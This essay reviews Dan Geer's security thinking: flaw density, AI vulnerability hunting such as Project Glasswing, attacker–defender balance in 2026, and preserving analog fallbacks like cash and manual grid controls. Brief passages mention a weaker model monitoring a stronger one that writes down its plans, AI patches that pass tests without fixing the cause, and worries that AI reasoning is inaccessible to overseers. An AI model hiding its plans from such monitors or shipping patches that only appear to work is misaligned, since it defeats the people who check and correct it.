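Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues may have found the same loss in doctors over a much shorter time, in a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer, during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6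 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so it could not separate lost skill from other changes. The centres did many more colonoscopies after they introduced the AI, and busier doctors may miss more. Even with AI assistance, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3 percent, lower than before the centres had the AI. The AI should have raised the rate, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well. The result justifies a controlled study of skill loss, but it is much weaker evidence than the simulator tests.

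### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Geer discussed attackers and defenders again in an interview with The Cipher Brief, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He still thought attackers had the advantage, but he expected machine learning to help answer the old question of whether flaws in software are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, finding and fixing them is worth the money, as long as programmers do not add new ones faster. If they are dense, he advised against looking for them at all.

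In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) argued that removing one flaw from six is real progress, but removing one from 6,000 is irrelevant. The comparison assumes that an attacker is equally likely to use any of the 6,000. If attackers and defenders have similar tools, both will tend to find the same easy flaws first. If current tools can find 60 of the 6,000, fixing those 60 gives real protection, at least until the tools improve.

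The overlap between searchers' findings can also be used to estimate the total number of flaws. Ecologists count fish this way by marking a catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish are in the next catch. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the estimate is 100 × 100 / 50, or 200 flaws. If only one is the same, the estimate is 10,000. The method underestimates the total when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones.

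Some evidence of overlap comes from Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic has used its Mythos model to search for flaws since April 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted two duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger in September and 1,670 in November, or 23 percent of the entries. Patrick Garrity, who wrote it, thinks other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, the supply of flaws that today's tools can find is limited. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security team, also expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. Neither source shows how many subtler flaws remain.

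Geer said that if nobody can tell whether flaws are sparse or dense, defenders should "default to instant recovery". In 2018 he had warned that instant recovery would produce "runaway trains" with no human in the loop, and he did not explain in the interview how to avoid them.

Some of his suggestions carry less of that risk. He said that anyone who updates software automatically needs, at the very least, automatic rollback to the previous version. Rollback needs little judgement, since the earlier version has already worked, and it would suit an accident like the CrowdStrike outage. It is less useful against an attack because the old version may contain the flaw that let the attacker in. Geer also wanted tests like those regulators gave banks after 2008. A company would have to show that it could keep operating if, say, it lost a third of its network capacity and staff had to reinstall half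 its desktop computers by hand.

Having AI write the repairs is riskier. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to fix six serious and complex flaws. Few patches met their standard for success, which was to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Some patches passed the tests without removing the cause, which is especially dangerous in an automatic system that installs any patch that passes. Six hard cases cannot show how well models fix routine flaws, but they support Geer's 2018 warning.

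An AI system may need a second one to supervise it. Geer asked whether that would take half as much power again, twice as much or ten times as much, but he gave no figure. The OpenAI experiment is somewhat encouraging, because a less capable model could monitor a more capable one as long as the stronger model wrote down its plans.

Generative AI is also hard to test. Conventional software mostly gives the same output for the same input, but the output of generative AI varies, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Geer suggested something like clinical trials, with gradual introduction and rules for stopping early, but doubted that any trial could represent what happens when the whole world starts using a system. If he is right, the first realistic test of a system is its public launch, and people begin to depend on it before the results are known.

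By June 2025 Geer was less confident about interrogatability too. He and Dave Aitel, a former National Security Agency computer scientist who had joined OpenAI, warned that autonomy means "losing the plot". People would not know why an AI fixed a flaw, or even why it counted something as a flaw, and its reasoning would be "fundamentally inaccessible". Under the 2018 rule, people should not trust such a system. Yet Aitel and Geer called for continuous monitoring by AI and for automated defences to replace human-paced ones. They did not reconcile the two positions. The most likely explanation is that they thought attackers would move too fast for defenders to wait for the AI's reasons.

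### Attackers and defenders in 2026

By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with helping researchers find most of them. VulnCheck also estimates that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at 1.4 percent, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*.

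A steady share of twice as many published flaws still means twice as many exploited ones, roughly 1,400 instead of 670. Other counts show slower growth. Cisco Talos found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent while published flaws rose 105 percent. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher (Greig 2026, *Google*). Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, advises against dividing exploited flaws by published ones, since published flaws have multiplied partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue the official identifiers. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide to danger, and it is rising in all these counts.

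Google's researchers attributed the rise mainly to flaws that already had a patch. An attacker can use AI to compare the software before and after a patch and work out which flaw it fixed. Aitel and Geer had predicted this in 2025, when they wrote that every patch would in effect become a public disclosure. Healey puts the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use at three hours, down from ten months five years earlier, while organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch. These figures are the best support for Geer's view that attackers keep the advantage. The advantage they show comes from slow patching, since both sides can now find flaws quickly.

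Project Glasswing has the same bottleneck. Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by 2 November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the flaws it had passed to the software's maintainers, its public ledger listed 4,866 as awaiting a fix and only 217 as fixed. Anthropic said in October that it didn't have enough people to check what its models found. Maintainers now do some of that checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and rejected 19.

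The ledger covers only open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Well-staffed companies may therefore be gaining on attackers while small projects fall behind. Companies that build products on those projects inherit the unfixed flaws.

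In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Bruce Schneier, Geer's co-author in 2003, describes how defenders might win. He argues that patching a flaw permanently denies it to attackers, and that AI could remove most flaws before a program's release. AI could also write custom programs for each user, giving attackers fewer identical targets. That diversity may be weaker than he hopes, because programs written separately by AI have tended to share mistakes. He also imagines networks that find and patch their own flaws, which is close to Geer's instant recovery. He is unsure whether AI can patch flaws as well as it finds them, and whether attackers could corrupt the defending systems.

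Healey expects defenders to struggle at first. He compares the near future with the years around 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm reached almost every vulnerable machine on the Internet in under ten minutes. Attackers did not need to deceive anyone, because so many computers had the same flaw. As software improved, the most serious intruders relied more on deception. Healey thinks AI will make widespread flaws the main cause of incidents again, until defenders have cleared the backlog of flaws.

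He thinks AI defences may eventually prevail, but mainly for wealthy organisations and customers of the largest technology companies. Industrial controls, medical devices and home routers would often remain unprotected. Those with protection would depend on a handful of American and Chinese firms. In 2026 the US government briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a defence that relied on either would have lost it without an attack. By buying protection from the same few suppliers, defenders would create the kind of singleton technology Geer had warned about.

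## Keeping non-digital alternatives: the proposal and the response, 2018 to 2026

In *A Rubicon*, Geer proposes that a society this dependent on software keep its older ways of working in use. His central thesis is that "an accessible, continuously exercised analog option" is essential to both national security and an inclusive society. An analog option is a non-digital way to do a job, such as paying by paper cheque or turning a valve by hand.

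For a non-digital alternative to help in an emergency, people must be able to reach it, and enough of them must use it routinely to keep it working. Geer compares old technologies to endangered species, which a zoo cannot save if their habitat disappears. A telephone exchange in a museum would be little help, because it has no lines and nobody remembers how to run it.

### The cost of rebuilding

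Geer thought this choice was close to irreversible. The manual systems that still exist are "fully amortized", meaning their owners have finished paying for them. He argued that keeping them would be affordable, but that if they rotted away, no government could raise enough in taxes to recreate them. He expected skills to be lost too, because no balance sheet would ever justify keeping them.

Geer's case is stronger if it rests on the difference between the cost of keeping a system and the cost of rebuilding it. Money already spent on a system is not a reason to keep it, and the owner still has to pay for maintenance, spare parts and staff.

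Suppose a water company can keep its manual controls working for $1 million a year. A long computer failure would do $500 million of damage without the controls and $200 million with them, so they would prevent $300 million of damage. The company puts the chance of such a failure at 1 in 500 a year, which makes the controls worth $600,000 a year on average. That is less than they cost, so the company scraps them. Later it learns that the chance is 1 in 50, which would make the controls worth $6 million a year, or $5 million after running costs. But if rebuilding them costs $100 million, the company would need twenty years to earn that back, and it may well decide not to rebuild. It would have kept the controls if it had known the true risk, but Geer argues that nobody knows it.

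"Irreversible" is too strong a word for smaller changes. The US Navy has replaced touchscreen controls with buttons and levers because of accidents, and it has resumed teaching navigation by the stars. Both examples come from *The Limits to Digitalization* (2022), a presentation by Philipp Reisinger of SBA Research, a security research centre in Vienna. But a navy can order changes to its ships and training, while nobody can order similar changes across a country's shops, hospitals and telephone companies.

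Geer expected some readers to reply that a country could rebuild after a digital disaster with insurance and taxes, as California did after the Tubbs fire of 2017. He answered that people willingly share the cost of a risk only while any of them might be the victim, and that detailed data would show who was more likely to suffer. This argument is not convincing by itself, because motor insurers handle unequal risks by charging unequal premiums. Simultaneous losses are a more serious problem for insurers. In his interview with The Cipher Brief, Geer quoted the reinsurer Munich Re, which said it would give up cyber insurance altogether rather than cover cyber war, because the industry might not survive the losses. Taxpayers would then have to pay for rebuilding.

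### Ukraine and the older industrial countries

Geer believed that countries with a complete analog infrastructure had an advantage over those that went straight to digital systems. The older systems act as firebreaks against a spreading failure. A country that skipped landlines for mobile phones has no copper network to fall back on. But countries with analog systems keep their advantage only if they maintain the equipment.

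Geer's evidence that manual methods work came from two emergencies. When the computers at Beth Israel hospital failed in 2002, staff over fifty kept the hospital running on paper. After an attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off more than 225,000 people in December 2015, operators used manual controls to restore power within hours. They were still using those controls months later, according to the law professors Citron and Eichensehr in *Resilience for a Digital Age* (2025). A fallback may therefore need enough staff for months, which costs much more than a few hours of overtime.

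Ukraine did well because it had modernised less, which also complicates Geer's point about older industrial countries. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on a bill about the power grid, observed that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. Citron and Eichensehr cite reporting from 2016 that many American grid control systems had no manual backup. The United States had built its analog grid long before Geer wrote, but by then it had already given up part of the advantage that grid provided.

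The two emergencies also differed in what the computers did. In Ukraine they only directed switches that people could also operate by hand, while at Beth Israel they held and moved the information itself, so paper had to replace all of that work. Analog fallbacks are therefore most promising where software controls a machine that people can also control directly. In another of Geer's examples, the head of New York City's water department was not worried that computers would misread the date in 2000, because the city had mechanical valves and maps of where they were. The valves would have been much less useful without the maps.

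### What manual systems cannot do

Manual systems usually handle less work. If a hospital can process 1,000 laboratory tests a day by computer and 300 on paper, staff have to decide which 300 matter most, ideally before the computers fail. A fallback that provides 30 percent of a service can still save many lives if it covers the most important work. Geer accepted the reduced capacity, calling inefficiency a small sacrifice for resilience, and in the Cipher Brief interview he spoke of being able to operate in a "diminished mode".

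Staffing is a harder problem. Companies automate largely to employ fewer people, so keeping the workers that automation would replace gives up much of the saving. SBA Research asks whether enough workers would still know the old methods, and how they would reach remote sites in an emergency. It also points out that suppliers are withdrawing analog products and spare parts, so old equipment tends to become more expensive to keep.

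Regular practice also has drawbacks. A hospital that worked on paper one day a month would spend 240 days on paper over twenty years, perhaps to prepare for a single four-day failure. If paper causes more mistakes, those 240 days could harm more patients than the failure would. Regular use therefore makes much more sense for critical tasks that staff can practise safely than for an entire hospital. SBA Research recommends regular exercises and mentions a "day without SCADA" (the networked software that supervises industrial equipment).

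A manual fallback for one part of a service also does not help if another necessary part fails. When ransomware hit the American company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, it did not reach the pipeline's controls. The company stopped delivering fuel anyway, supposedly because it could not do without its billing system, which hand-operated valves could not have replaced.

People also cannot take over a machine that an attacker has destroyed. In a 2007 test, the Idaho National Laboratory used a program to open and close a diesel generator's circuit breakers out of step with the grid until the generator blew up. SBA Research quotes the head of a Florida power company, who said he could deal with disruption but not with the destruction of equipment that takes a long time to replace.

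A disconnected digital backup is sometimes enough. When the NotPetya malware struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, the company had no offline backup of its domain controllers, the servers that control who can log in to the network. One copy survived in Ghana because a local power cut had taken it offline. An offline copy costs far less than a parallel paper system, and SBA Research recommends offline backups and isolated networks where analog methods are impractical. These measures do not protect against a flaw that the backup shares with the original, which is a reason to keep a non-digital alternative where failure would do the most harm.

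None of this is likely to happen without outside pressure. Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* says that "redundancies are unprofitable", at least over the short periods by which investors judge companies. Citron and Eichensehr suggest that governments could require or encourage companies to prepare, and regulators could ask about spare equipment in the disclosures companies already make.

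### Cash and the right to stay offline

Geer linked security to freedom because people who stay offline keep the old procedures in use for everyone else. He wanted the law to guarantee, where necessary, that people could stay offline without living in "medieval conditions". He also argued that no technology should hold a monopoly, just as no company should.

His one example was cash. In 2018, he wrote, Massachusetts was the only state that required merchants to accept it. Each cash sale gives a cashier practice at making change and the bank a reason to keep supplying notes and coins. That practice and supply let people who normally pay by card use cash if the card network fails.

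Geer said of security and inclusion that "you get both or you get neither". This is true only where the public's ordinary use keeps the fallback working, as it does with cash. A government could make every power company keep hand-operated switches while forcing all its citizens to file taxes online, or protect cash while letting the grid become fully automatic.

Several places have since joined Massachusetts. New Jersey, Rhode Island, Philadelphia and San Francisco passed laws against cashless shops in 2019, followed by New York City in 2020 and Colorado in 2021. Supporters mostly argued that cashless shops shut out people who have no bank account. Norway, where very few people still use cash, strengthened the right to pay with it in October 2024. Its government gave both of Geer's reasons, that some people cannot use digital payments and that everyone may need cash in a crisis. Since January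 2026 Australia has required larger fuel and grocery retailers to take cash.

These laws protect only part of the system. A shop that accepts cash may still need electricity and a network connection to run its till. If cash machines fail along with card payments, people can spend only the cash they already have.

### How readers responded

Bruce Schneier posted about "A Rubicon" on his blog, Schneier on Security, in March 2018. The post drew dozens of comments, many of them about the paper's prose. One reader found it "unintelligible", and another gave up at the second paragraph. A third, posting as Thunderbird, skimmed the whole paper, agreed with many of its points "once I figured out what they were", and wished somebody would condense it to three pages. Other readers enjoyed it, and a short online notice that April called it "an easy read".

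The complaints mattered because several people who might have argued with Geer stopped reading before they reached his proposal. One commenter summarized his argument in verse and wrongly claimed he had said that society had already crossed the Rubicon.

The longest argument was about Geer's first sentence, in which he states as an axiom that cybersecurity and the future of humanity are now "conjoined". Clive Robinson, who also objected to Geer's treatment of redundancy, saw no compelling reason to accept this. He wrote that people had lived without computers until recently and might do something stupid enough to lose them again. Bob replied that such a catastrophe would make any planning pointless. Others debated whether an axiom is a self-evident truth or just an assumption. Geer would have done better to leave the sentence out, because his case for analog options depends on hidden links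 between systems and would be just as strong if cybersecurity mattered only to hospitals and power companies.

A commenter called Mountain, who claimed close involvement in the investigation of Air France flight 447, made a more serious objection. Mountain thought one fatal accident in five million departures was acceptable and that chasing further safety could become a wasteful obsession. Mountain's answer to pilots' fading skills was to remove the cockpit and trust the machines. That may be reasonable for aviation, where failures are well counted, but nobody has a comparable record of failures that stop many services at once.

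NotClive, who had read more of Geer's work, thought Geer was asking for a "plan B" that was expensive, of no immediate use and, with luck, never needed. NotClive worried that the government would make only a token effort and achieve nothing.

Geer's influence is clearest in the SBA Research presentation. Reisinger opens with Geer's remark about countries that built complete analog systems, lists *A Rubicon* first among his readings, and closes with Geer's warning about the cost of rebuilding. He adds his own cases, including the British health service's use of "outdated" fax machines during the WannaCry attack of 2017. In a second version of the talk, SBA Research narrows the proposal to analog fallbacks for certain organisations and their most critical processes, which avoids much of the cost of Geer's broader plan.

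*A Rubicon* seems to have drawn almost no direct response from policymakers. Some writers on policy do support keeping non-digital alternatives, but some of that support did not come from the paper. Citron and Eichensehr, for example, recommend keeping low-tech or no-tech versions of important systems and training staff to use them. They take their definition from an essay that Eichensehr published in 2016, two years before *A Rubicon*.

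### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

Geer endorsed one bill, Senate Bill 79, which Senators Jim Risch and Angus King had introduced in January 2017. He called it "precisely the kind of step that must be taken" and said it addressed the need to run the most critical infrastructure by analog, disconnected means. The bill was more modest than his description. The Office of Senator Jim Risch (2017) advertised a "retro" approach to protecting the power grid, but the bill would only "examine" replacing computer-connected devices with analog and human-operated ones.

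The *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (Congressional Record, 2018), which the Senate passed in December 2018, proposed a two-year pilot programme in which energy companies could volunteer to work with the national laboratories. They would look for new kinds of weakness and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical controls, including analog systems. A working group would also write a national engineering strategy. The bill authorised $11.5 million and gave no agency the power to issue new regulations. Companies would face no liability for staying out. The bill required nobody to replace anything, so the headline of Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018) was unjustified.

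The House of Representatives did not act on the measure before the session ended (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2019). The sponsors tried again, and it became law in December 2019 as section 5726 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, according to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*.

Geer's paper did not start this process, since senators had introduced an earlier version of the bill in June 2016, twenty months before he published it. Senator Jim Risch's office says in *Risch, King Bill Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks Becomes Law* (2019) that Ukraine's experience helped inspire the bill. Senator Angus King's office explains in *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks* that manual procedures are attractive because an attacker would have to physically touch the equipment. An enemy would need people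 in a hundred places to turn a hundred hand-operated switches, whereas one person abroad might switch off a hundred substations through a network.

Patricia Hoffman of the Department of Energy told senators in 2017 that her office had invested more than $210 million in cybersecurity research since 2010, about eighteen times what the act authorised. Her examples included a "self-healing" security framework and protection for cloud software. These projects would add more digital technology to protect digital systems, which Geer thought people did too readily.

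In June 2022 the department published the National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy. Cyber-informed engineering means designing a plant so that even a successful intruder cannot cause the worst kinds of damage. SBA Research describes a device that protects spinning machinery in this way. A weight on a spring moves outward as the machine speeds up, and at the maximum safe speed it trips a valve that releases the steam driving the machine. The device contains no software, so an attacker cannot hack it. It might save a machine from destruction, but it does not let anyone run the plant by hand. The strategy is mainly about designing systems better, whereas Geer wanted to preserve existing manual ones.

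### Has the window narrowed?

Government advice has moved closer to Geer's position. In May 2025 four US agencies, including the Department of Energy and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told operators of industrial equipment to maintain and practise the ability to run it manually. In January 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners advised operators to plan how they would isolate such equipment from outside networks. Manual operation helps both against a remote attacker and when the software itself has failed. Isolation helps only against the attacker, because the isolated equipment still runs on software.

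Geer's later proposals were less specific. After the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024, he called for "pre-built, testable mitigations" but did not say that any should be non-digital. In a Cipher Brief interview a few months later, he said he wanted to preserve separate ways of operating "to the extent we can".

The chance to keep non-digital alternatives has probably improved a little for cash, which more laws protect now than in 2018. It has probably shrunk for infrastructure, because equipment wears out and experienced workers retire regardless of official advice. A utility that has kept its hand-operated switches can follow the 2025 guidance by training people to use them. Many American grid operators already had no manual backup in 2016 and would have to install one first, at the kind of cost Geer had hoped to avoid.
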